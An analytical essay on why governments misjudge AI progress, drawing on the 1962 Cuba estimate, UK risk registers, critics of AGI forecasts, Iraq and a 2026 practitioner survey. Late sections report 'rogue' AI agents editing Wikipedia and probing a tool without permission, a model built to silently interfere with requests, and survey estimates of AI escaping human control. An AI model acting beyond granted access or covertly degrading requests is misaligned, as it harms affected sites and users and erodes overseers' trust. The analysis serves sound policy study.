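Later work suggests that how growth is presented affects how well people estimate it. In 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans tended to perceive the coronavirus as spreading linearly, and that brief instruction reduced this error. The effect of instruction conflicts with the 1975 result, perhaps because the instructions differed. Also in 2020, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when told how long cases took to double instead of the daily growth rate.

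The tendency to underestimate exponential growth affects unaided guesses. An analyst can avoid it by plotting the figures or using a spreadsheet, but a minister who hears "about twice as good as last year" in a briefing may still underestimate the growth. Knowing whether the growth will last is harder, and a spreadsheet can't settle it. Epidemics run out of people to infect, and many technologies improve quickly before levelling off. An intuitive guess that would be too low if the doubling continued will sometimes be right because the doubling stopped.

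### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

Organisations can give continuity too much weight even when their staff are skilled and careful. On 19 September 1962, as Soviet weapons poured into Cuba, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Moscow was unlikely to place long-range nuclear missiles there. The CIA's Board of National Estimates, led by Sherman Kent, had drafted it. Aerial photographs taken on 14 October showed the missiles. An introduction to Kent's essays in the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* counts the estimate among the greatest blunders in American intelligence estimating. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, admitted that the estimate was wrong but defended the way his colleagues had reached it.

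In 1962, US intelligence analysts had no direct evidence of Soviet intentions in Cuba, so they inferred them from the military buildup there and from precedent. The buildup looked like an effort to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. Soviet leaders had been cautious throughout the Cold War, and putting missiles in Cuba would be a very large risk. The analysts wrote that the missiles would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but that deploying them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They thought a submarine base was more likely.

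Kent denied that his staff had ignored warnings. Observers had sent more than a thousand reports from Cuba in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that might have pointed to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, and none had arrived by 19 September. He concluded that the analysts had missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Kent saw some vindication when Khrushchev backed down in October, because the analysts had correctly judged the American reaction that Khrushchev misjudged.

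More than 40 years later, Smith (2007) replied in a CIA journal with *The Perils of Analysis*. Smith accepted that the analysts had asked the right question but thought they had failed to test a crucial assumption, that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. The estimate presents this assumption as an observation that the Soviets "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke an invasion. According to Smith, Khrushchev had calculated that the missiles would deter an invasion if they were already operational when Washington found out. Kent acknowledged that his staff had not pursued that argument, and although they had thought of the missiles, they apparently missed why Khrushchev wanted them.

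Smith's criticism has the advantage of hindsight, and he admits that checking the assumption might not have changed the conclusion. Checking it would at least have shown the estimate's readers what the conclusion depended on. The continuity assumption was partly explicit here, since the estimate cited Soviet practice as its reason, but it did not cover what would make Soviet leaders depart from that practice.

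The case applies imperfectly to AI. Kent's analysts were predicting one decision by a small group of people who were hiding it, whereas AI progress comes from thousands of decisions, and AI companies publish many of their results. On the other hand, the analysts had a long record of Soviet caution to draw on, and there is no comparable record for systems that are only a few years old.

### When continuity is a good default

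Kent argued more broadly that expecting people to behave as before usually works. He claimed hundreds of correct estimates, and he said the method succeeds because certain constants narrow a foreign leader's choices. The leader is normally sane, has to discuss decisions with advisers, knows his country's traditional interests and is well informed. While these constants hold, an analyst can predict his behaviour with some confidence.

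The same reasoning supports many cautious forecasts about technology. Armies keep ships and aircraft for decades, laws take years to pass, and people are slow to change how they work. A forecast that next year's defence ministry will look much like this year's will nearly always be right. Kent also warned against the alternative of predicting all the worst things an enemy could do. He thought readers would tire of the false alarms or be frightened into a bad decision.

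A forecast can be accurate most of the time and still be a poor guide to preparation. Suppose continuity holds in 95 cases out of 100. An analyst who always predicts it is right 95 percent of the time but misses every break. If preparing for a break costs 1 unit and being caught unprepared costs 50, never preparing costs 250 units over the 100 cases (5 × 50). Always preparing costs 100 if preparation works perfectly, though real preparation works less well and costs more. Under these invented figures, preparing is the better choice whenever the chance of a break exceeds 2 percent, even when continuity is still the best forecast.

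The analyst who adds four hours to the figure every six months assumes that the size of each step stays constant, while the one who doubles it assumes a constant rate of growth. A planner who says that AI will develop as it has so far must therefore explain which feature of the past will continue and what keeps it steady. The factors keeping it steady could include the supply of chips, the cost of electricity and the need for human approval. If the planner expects one of these limits to disappear, it no longer supports the forecast.

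### Agreement, adversaries and budgets

Critics of joint estimates often suspect that coordination pulls agencies' judgments towards the middle. Suppose six agencies put the chance of an event at 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 40 percent. The median is 4 percent, and the agreed text might describe the event as "very unlikely". That wording leaves out the most useful information if the agency that said 40 percent has a special source. But the agency may just be wrong, in which case the reader is better off with the joint estimate, and averaging many judgments often improves accuracy.

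The Cuba estimate passed through at least eight stages of drafting and review. Kent described the aim of this process as the best agreed judgment, with any dissent identified separately. The most famous dissenter was John McCone, the director of central intelligence. According to Smith, McCone told a special group of the National Security Council on 10 August 1962 that he believed the Soviets would risk placing offensive missiles in Cuba, and he held to this view against Kent and Ray Cline, the CIA's head of analysis. McCone delivered his view to senior officials himself, and his own analysts sincerely disagreed with him, so the case does not show that coordination suppressed it. The worry about coordination is an old one, and Cline himself wrote an article called "Is Intelligence Overcoordinated?" Good evidence on how often coordination has removed a correct minority view is hard to find.

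Kent's rules for revising an estimate may matter more for AI. The board would reopen an estimate only if the subject was important and firm new evidence showed a significant departure from its earlier judgment. It would not normally reopen one just to change "probably" to "almost certainly". The rule made sense for an office that produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, and daily reports carried the smaller news. But a technology can change greatly through many small improvements, none of which would trigger a revision on its own.

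Security agencies also organise much of their work around adversaries. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that writers on defence have traditionally defined strategic surprise as an unexpected act by a rival, but technology can also cause disruption that nobody intended. An office that studies China's plans has more reason to ask how China might use AI than to ask what happens if an American company's system fails in a way that neither country wants. This is a plausible explanation of how agencies divide their attention, but Langan Riekhof and Lin do not measure how the focus on adversaries affects anyone's judgment.

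Budget cycles may contribute as well. The Pentagon begins preparing a budget about two years before it can spend the money, and a quantity that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold in that time. A budget could therefore reflect an old view of AI even if the officials who wrote it no longer expect the future to resemble the present. Showing that budget cycles also shape beliefs would require evidence that officials stop considering changes they cannot fund until the next cycle.

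### The UK's rules for listing risks

A risk register is an official list of possible emergencies, ranked by how likely and how harmful they are. The UK keeps an internal one, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and publishes an external version, the National Risk Register. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that the rules behind these lists exclude by definition the unfamiliar emergencies that advanced AI might cause. They write that the NSRA leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. They propose planning around what a government must be able to do, rather than around a list of emergencies.

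Those numbers have a real source. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an undated extract from the NSRA's internal guidance that contains both. Under that guidance, a risk needed a credible possibility of occurring in the next two years. In general this meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. Attacks could qualify another way, if credible evidence showed that somebody had the intent and capability to carry one out and that the UK was vulnerable. (The guidance also gives the minimum as 0.00001 percent, a slip for 0.001 percent that would make it 100 times lower.)

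The two-year limit has not always applied to every risk. In 2015 the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* used a five-year horizon. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register used five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps that division. Mengesha and colleagues miss this change, perhaps because the works they cite alongside their claim date from 2018 and 2021.

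| Claim by Mengesha and colleagues | Check against UK documents |
|---|---|
| Officials must estimate likelihood | Correct; the 2026 method ranks every listed acute risk by likelihood and impact |
| The horizon is two years | Correct for malicious acts; five years for other risks since at least 2023 |
| There is a minimum of 1 in 100,000 a year | In the older internal guidance, with an alternative test for attacks; the 2026 guide's account of the method gives no minimum, and its lowest band is "below 0.2 percent" |
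| AI counts as a chronic risk, not an acute one | Correct, but officials must also show how AI could worsen acute emergencies |

The minimum likelihood is probably the least important of these rules for AI. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year would be a hundred times the minimum, and Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts are well above it. The demand for evidence is a bigger obstacle. The older guidance let officials set a risk aside for later review if there was too little evidence to assess it. This resembles the loop Schelling described, in which planners do not study an unfamiliar danger because they know too little about it. The test for attacks has a similar weakness. If next year's AI could give criminals a capability they lack today, evidence that they have it will arrive late.

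Classifying AI as a chronic risk can also keep specific AI emergencies off the register. The government assesses chronic risks, which are long-term pressures such as climate change, in a separate document. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and pointed to an AI risk register kept by the technology department. The guide to the 2026 register, published on 14 July, describes new entries for digital failures and disruption to data infrastructure, but none for loss of control over AI.

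A good defence of these rules is that the Cabinet Office chooses representative emergencies and prepares for their shared effects, rather than trying to list every risk. Plans for a national blackout would help whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI system had caused it. But they would not cover how to shut down software that was copying itself between data centres in several countries.

Listing a risk does not guarantee good preparation either. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped the UK register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19 that people could spread without symptoms. Officials widened the entry after that disaster, and the 2026 register covers a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen.

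### Testing these causes on analysts who judge AI

A researcher could repeat the psychological experiments with working analysts. One group would see a full list of ways that AI might cause a crisis within five years, and another would see the list with several major items removed. If the second group's estimate for "other" was barely higher than the first's, the fault-tree result would hold for analysts too. Two more groups could estimate the likelihood of "a crisis caused by AI", with only one group seeing it broken into parts. In a third test, analysts could extend a real series of AI results, first without labels and then with them. If they extended the unlabelled series correctly but guessed too low once they knew the subject was AI, poor arithmetic could not explain the error.

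All three tests would need a comparison topic, such as pandemics. If wording shifted judgments about both topics equally, the weakness would be general rather than specific to AI. If answers stayed the same under every wording, that would suggest that cautious analysts had reasons for their caution. The researcher would also have to score the forecasts against later events, because an estimate can shift with its wording and still be too high.

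The best evidence on the organisational causes would come from official files. Historians could compare analysts' private estimates with the text their agencies agreed on, and check which came closer to what happened. Auditors could examine the AI risks that officials left off a register and record why each was left off. The rules would deserve much of the blame if most were excluded because of the register's time horizon or a lack of evidence, but less if officials had examined the risks and found them unconvincing.

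Any of these tests could also show the opposite bias. Analysts who read about AI every day may have a long, detailed list of AI dangers in mind and only a vague idea of how a project might stall. The same errors would then lead them to expect too much change.

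## The case that planners overestimate AI

Some critics worry that governments are making the opposite mistake and expecting too much of AI too soon. They accept that AI is useful and will keep improving, but they think societies absorb new technology slowly. They also think a government that prepares for imminent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will neglect more likely problems and may create new ones.

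The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable with electricity or the internet, which changed the world over several decades. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. Their argument covers the economy, cyberattacks, terrorism and the powers that governments might claim, and other critics have extended it to war.

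### From a new method to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI progress as three steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into applications, and people and organisations adopt those applications and change how they work. Each step has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does little to speed up the other two. Suppose invention takes one year, application three and adoption ten. Doubling the speed of invention would shorten the whole process from 14 years to 13 and a half.

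Researchers often invent new AI methods quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, exaggerate what those methods achieve. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of test takers on the American bar exam. The exam rewards knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model could prepare a legal filing, which involves strategic choices that reasonable lawyers disagree about.

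AI is slower to come into use where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because letting a car learn from its crashes could kill people.

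Adoption can take longer still. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently. The benefits hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

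This argument is strongest for economic change and for large organisations such as defence ministries, which have to buy, test and approve whatever they use. It is much weaker for attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can misuse a model on the day it comes out. Their argument about misuse therefore depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability.

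### Why they prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on protecting whatever an AI might damage. They call this resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In phishing, for example, an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. The model that drafts the email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief, so a rule against writing such emails will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training help no matter who wrote the message. Screening orders for synthetic biological material would also help against a terrorist who had never used AI.

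Narayanan and Kapoor reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models. It appeals to people who fear superintelligence, since a government can watch a few companies more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling. A single leaked model could defeat it. It would also leave more people dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

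Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the odds of a car accident because they have records of many similar ones, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk because its true probability may be zero. They compare it to the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled out an impact. They want research to reduce the uncertainty about AI before governments take drastic measures. But astronomers could safely track the asteroid years before any possible impact, whereas people might learn that an AI system is dangerous only after it does damage.

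Resilience and nonproliferation sometimes conflict. Openly published models let more defenders search their own software for flaws, but publishing a model that nobody could control would be disastrous. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and would cautiously encourage open models for now, while keeping governments ready to change course. Many of their other proposals avoid the conflict. Early-warning systems, technical experts in government and protection for whistleblowers would help whether or not superintelligence arrives. Mitre, who takes AGI seriously, also wants officials who understand the technology. The main disagreement is over measures that would help in one of these futures and do harm in the other.

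### Judgment in war

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, applies the criticism to military affairs. He starts from the four activities in a military decision: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors now do much of the observing, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill gaps in the data by prediction. But the process still depends on judgment about goals, values and acceptable losses, which he thinks remains as human as it was in the Bronze Age. He expects automated forces to depend on people even more, and military organisations to become more complex.

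Lindsay is also suspicious of the motives behind talk of AGI. AI companies need investors, and defence contractors can sell more by warning that China or Russia could win the race. These incentives are a good reason to check the claims, but they do not make the claims false, since a contractor profits from a real threat as well as an invented one.

Lindsay finds contradictions in Henry Kissinger's last book, which the former secretary of state wrote with two technology executives. The book predicts that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, and also that machines will kill with great precision. Lindsay notes that a logician can prove anything from a contradiction. But these two predictions are compatible, because a government could have very accurate missiles without knowing what its rival was planning.

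His boldest claim is that the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 is "approximately zero". By AGI he means a single system that exceeds humans in every cognitive area, which is a more demanding standard than most economic definitions. His main reason, borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland, is that computers "don't give a damn", meaning they cannot make moral commitments to other people. This is a good reason to keep a machine from deciding whether to go to war, but it does not show that a machine will be unable to break into a power grid, which requires skill rather than moral commitment.

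### Stories that reach leaders

Some leaders have talked about AI in terms that worry these critics. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference in 2025 that when officials negotiated the EU's current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) quote the remark in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*. Although they think Europe is badly underprepared, they put the plausible window for AGI at 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier. Von der Leyen did not say what "approach" meant, so she may have meant something less than AGI, and her prediction is too vague to test or to base a budget on.

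U.S. Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a fictional company builds AI agents that speed up its research. Each generation helps build a better one, until one is superintelligent. In the darker of the two endings, that system wipes out humanity, leaving only some tame, bioengineered descendants.

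The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, welcomed the AI 2027 scenario's aim of rousing the public but considered it fiction. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he objected that it never explains how one generation of AI becomes the next. The scenario relies heavily on synthetic data, which are training examples that computers produce. These work well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check an invented example of how a drone war between India and Pakistan would unfold.

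Marcus also argued that the story needs many unlikely events to happen on time. He supposed eight independent events, each with a 5 percent chance, which makes the chance of all eight 0.05^8, or about 1 in 26 billion. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the events are independent. If the first event had a 5 percent chance but made each later one 50 percent likely, the chance of all eight would be about 1 in 2,600, which is 10 million times higher. Such links are plausible, since an AI that was excellent at research would make further breakthroughs more likely. Any detailed story is also improbable as a whole, but a planner cares about the much larger set of futures in which AI causes a serious crisis, whether or not the details match the story. Marcus himself would not rule out AGI within ten years.

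Defence planners can let a vivid story take the place of an estimate, and Montgomery and Nelson describe several ways this happens. Frightening images lead people to ignore how unlikely an event is, which psychologists call probability neglect. People also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story more likely than the same story with fewer details. "China builds AGI and attacks Taiwan" cannot be more probable than "China attacks Taiwan", but it may feel more probable because the first half seems to explain the second.

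Exotic scenarios can also distract planners from more ordinary ones. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to start. Planning for that attack encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. Bill Clinton increased spending on biological defence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise.

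Montgomery and Nelson still want planners to use scenarios, provided that they use several and include commonplace ones. They recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", with no major leaps in technology or in what organisations can do. This would remove many fantasies, but it also assumes there will be no such leaps, so a planner who followed the rule strictly in 1940 would have left out the atomic bomb.

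### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched for these weapons and found only a small number of old chemical munitions. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

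Saddam Hussein's government had obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and the analysts took this as a sign that it was hiding something. They had imagined the threat in detail, but few had seriously considered that Saddam might be hiding the fact that he had no such weapons. According to the Survey Group, he wanted Iran to think that he might still have them. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which reviewed the estimate in 2004, blamed a shared presumption that led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof. Some dissented, including the State Department's intelligence bureau, which doubted the nuclear claim.

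The mistake began when analysts assumed that Iraq would carry on as before, because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden parts of its programmes after the 1991 war. Assuming continuity can therefore lead planners to exaggerate a threat as easily as to neglect one. They could make the same error about AI by assuming that rapid progress must continue, or by treating a rival laboratory's secrecy as evidence of a breakthrough.

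Montgomery and Nelson connect Iraq to the "one percent doctrine", under which officials treat a threat with a 1 percent chance of being real as a certainty. This may describe how some officials thought, but it does not explain the estimate, in which analysts expressed high confidence. The analysts misjudged the probability rather than ignoring it. Better scenarios might have helped them if one had described an Iraq without weapons.

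### What overestimating AI could cost

The most direct cost of overestimating AI is wasted money. Lindsay fears that armed forces will buy AI at the expense of trained people, and that officers who rely on it too much will lose the ability to read and argue critically. He also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion in cumulative investment in American data centres by 2029. He thinks that if investors suddenly withdrew, the resulting financial crisis could threaten global security more than AGI would.

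Exaggeration could also speed up an arms race. Marcus thinks that stories of imminent AGI help companies raise money and that stories about conflict with China strengthen hawks in both countries. A government could take on the dangers of a race, win, and find that its lead had little military value. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that systems that excel in controlled settings often fail when an adversary is trying to defeat them.

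Fear of AI could also lead governments to claim emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan are most wary of measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who did not cause them, and bypass the normal legislative process. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Congress passed a narrower version. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI controls to be harder to limit, because enforcement would have to become stricter each time models became cheaper to build.

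False alarms also damage credibility. In early 2022 some European officials doubted correct American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, partly because they remembered the false alarm over Iraq. AI companies can lose trust in a similar way. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model would silently interfere with a small share of requests, a precaution it linked to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The software developer Simon Willison called the justification "pretty science-fiction" on his blog (Willison, 2026), and Anthropic abandoned the policy after an outcry from researchers.

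### Whether needless preparation is the cheaper mistake

The main reply to the critics is that being unprepared for advanced AI would do far more harm than preparing for something that never comes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and reviewed by researchers, makes a version of this argument. It points out that defence planners develop responses to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Planners look for situations that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, and the report proposes treating AGI the same way.

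In its simplest form, the argument recommends preparing whenever:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *H*

Here *p* is the chance of the disaster, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, *C* is the cost of preparation, and *H* is the harm preparation may do. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1 percent chance and would cost $1 trillion, and preparation would prevent half the loss. The expected benefit of preparing is $5 billion, so a $1 billion plan looks like a bargain if *H* is small.

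But a thousand imaginable disasters could pass the same test. Preparing for all of them at $1 billion each would cost $1 trillion, roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year. A planner must therefore rank them, which requires evidence about *p*, and critics say there is very little. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, the benefit in this example could range from $5 million to $50 billion, and an official could use the calculation to justify almost any budget.

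The comparison with Taiwan hides this difficulty. China claims the island and has ships and missiles that could attack it, so planners can study the threat directly. An AI danger would deserve similar treatment if researchers could describe how it would happen and show that existing systems can perform some of the steps. An AI that helps criminals break into hospital computers comes much closer to that standard than one that seizes control of the world.

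The reply also fails when preparation is dangerous. In October 2002 President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof about Iraq, which might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". He was saying that inaction would be the worse mistake. He chose to invade, and nearly 4,500 American service members and far more Iraqis died in the war. A government that believed a rival was close to a decisive AI might also sabotage the rival's data centres and start a war. A measure that raised the chance of a $10 trillion war by one percentage point would add $100 billion to *H*, 20 times the benefit in the example.

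The reply is therefore most convincing for measures that are cheap, reversible and harmless if AGI never arrives. For example, Negele and colleagues ask the Commission's president for a report on how Europe should prepare, which would cost little and wouldn't commit anyone to a date. The reply is much less convincing for a crash programme to build AGI, or for permanent controls on publishing research, because these could do great damage if the forecast behind them were wrong.

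### How the critics' claims look after the events of 2026

Events in 2026 weakened the claim that AI's risks arise only when someone deploys it. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, confirmed that "rogue" OpenAI agents had been active on its sites without permission. They edited pages, sent hundreds of thousands of data queries and tried to exploit a public note-taking tool. The edits seem to have begun in May. Willison (2026) guessed that most of the activity came from agents in training. If he is right, these systems affected outsiders before anyone released them as a product.

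This also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance that organisations would test a system in minor roles before giving it access to anything important. That safeguard works only if the system stays within the access it has been given. Their confidence in ordinary defences held up better, since the attempts to exploit Wikimedia's tool failed.

Marcus predicted in 2025 that AI research agents would remain "just a demo, still being debugged" for years. Agents that can work across other people's websites for months are more than a demo, but their running out of control does little to show the reliability he doubted. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if developers achieved it. By June 2026 Anthropic took the prospect seriously enough to change its product,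 which shows what the company feared but is weaker evidence about how near recursive self-improvement was.

Lindsay's near-zero odds now look more isolated. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, while a large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Forecasts can shift in the same direction and still be wrong, and some past forecasts predicted human-level AI far too early. But a planner who adopts Lindsay's figure now has to explain why all these methods are mistaken.

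The claim about slow economic change has held up better. The journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's dangers are abnormal, agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs. In May 2026 American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But national averages can hide losses among particular groups, and the change could still speed up.

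The critics' advice on resilience has hardly been tried. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this on the US government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking, which requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate. Both sides of the argument support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action on any of them.

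## The case that warnings exist and the failure is in acting on them

The third explanation for poor preparation is that officials have received good warnings about AI and have not acted on them. The lack of federal action on measures that both sides support fits this explanation. If it is right, more vivid scenarios and briefings will do little good, because officials already know the information in them.

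### Betts on surprise despite warning

The political scientist Richard Betts made the military version of this argument in a 1980 article, "Surprise Despite Warning". Most major wars since 1939 had begun with a surprise attack, and the victims usually had good evidence that one was coming. Betts thought that writers on surprise attack focused on how to collect better intelligence, when the harder problem was getting leaders to respond to it. He also complained that these writers built theories on single cases and treated surprise as all or nothing, although a government can expect a war and be wrong only about its date or place.

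In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) blamed the success of surprise attacks on political leaders' disbelief rather than on any failure by intelligence services to warn them. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of June 1941, but he believed he could prevent it by not taking defensive measures that might provoke Germany. Betts found similar missed opportunities before the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts.

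The word "disbelief" covers both dismissal and inaction. A leader who calls a report absurd and files it away has dismissed the danger. Stalin, at least in Betts's account, had considered that he might be invaded but decided that preparing for it would provoke an attack. A more vivid picture of the invasion would not have answered that argument.

Warnings can also conflict with what a government is already trying to do. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, cites research by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett on the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They concluded that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of all three, but that presidents and defence leaders were pursuing other policies, some of which the warnings contradicted. A president who has told voters that a war is nearly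 won has a strong motive to doubt a report that the enemy is about to attack.

Doubting a warning can be reasonable, too. Suppose a rival means to attack in 20 crises out of 1,000, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of those and in 20 percent of the rest. They will give 18 correct warnings and 196 false ones. Only about 8 percent of the warnings will be correct, so a leader who doubts every one will usually be right. Historians then study the cases in which the attack came, where the doubt looks foolish. Still, an 8 percent chance of attack justifies some precautions.

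Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* takes up Betts's point about degrees and places the results of warning on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. A spectrum suits AI because a government can be well warned about the general danger but poorly warned about the event that eventually happens.

### What changes when the warning is about AI

The attackers Betts studied hid their preparations, but AI companies sell their systems and publish many of their test results, so general warnings are easy to find. Warnings specific enough for an official to act on are much rarer, because they would have to identify which system might do what, roughly when, and which office should respond.

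Responding to warnings about AI also takes longer than responding to a military threat. An army can mobilise in days and stand down when the crisis passes, but a government that wants its own experts to test AI systems has to recruit them well before it needs them. Many of the loudest warnings come from companies that want investors or from groups that campaign for regulation. Officials have a legitimate reason to discount them, just as Stalin had reason to suspect that Britain wanted to draw him into its war.

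These differences make inaction more likely than it was in Betts's cases, even among officials who believe the warnings, but they are not evidence that officials do believe them.

### What 111 practitioners expect

The best evidence on belief is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87 percent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. The respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors on the National Security Council staff.

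The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Superintelligence required significantly exceeding humans in all of them.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI emerge? | Median best guess 2032; 63 percent expected it by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035 |
| When will AGI give way to superintelligence? | Median 2038; 20 respondents said never |
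| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent |
| How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher; most put it lower |
| Will reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39 percent confident, 39 percent sceptical, 5 percent very confident |
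| What are the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats? | Speed of response (59 percent), laws and regulation (48 percent), coordination between government and companies (38 percent) |
| Could operators regain control of an AI that exceeded its limits in cyberspace? (42 respondents) | 48 percent said it depended on how people had built the system; 28 percent were somewhat confident, and nobody was highly confident |

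The respondents had little confidence in institutions. The gaps they named most often concerned how governments organise themselves rather than what the technology can do. In written comments they said that the government had no independent way to test AI systems, too few technical experts, and no process for deciding how to respond to a sign of lost control. Almost none of the 42 who answered questions on nuclear weapons thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

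Their preferences also differ from the industry's direction. Only 10 percent wanted developers to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is what the leading companies are trying to build. Some 96 percent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. On the pace of development, 38 percent wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed.

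Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, wrote in the foreword that the practitioners had largely reached the right verdict, but that this had not been enough to get their institutions to act. They called this gap between judgment and action "the finding underneath all other findings".

### How much weight the survey can bear

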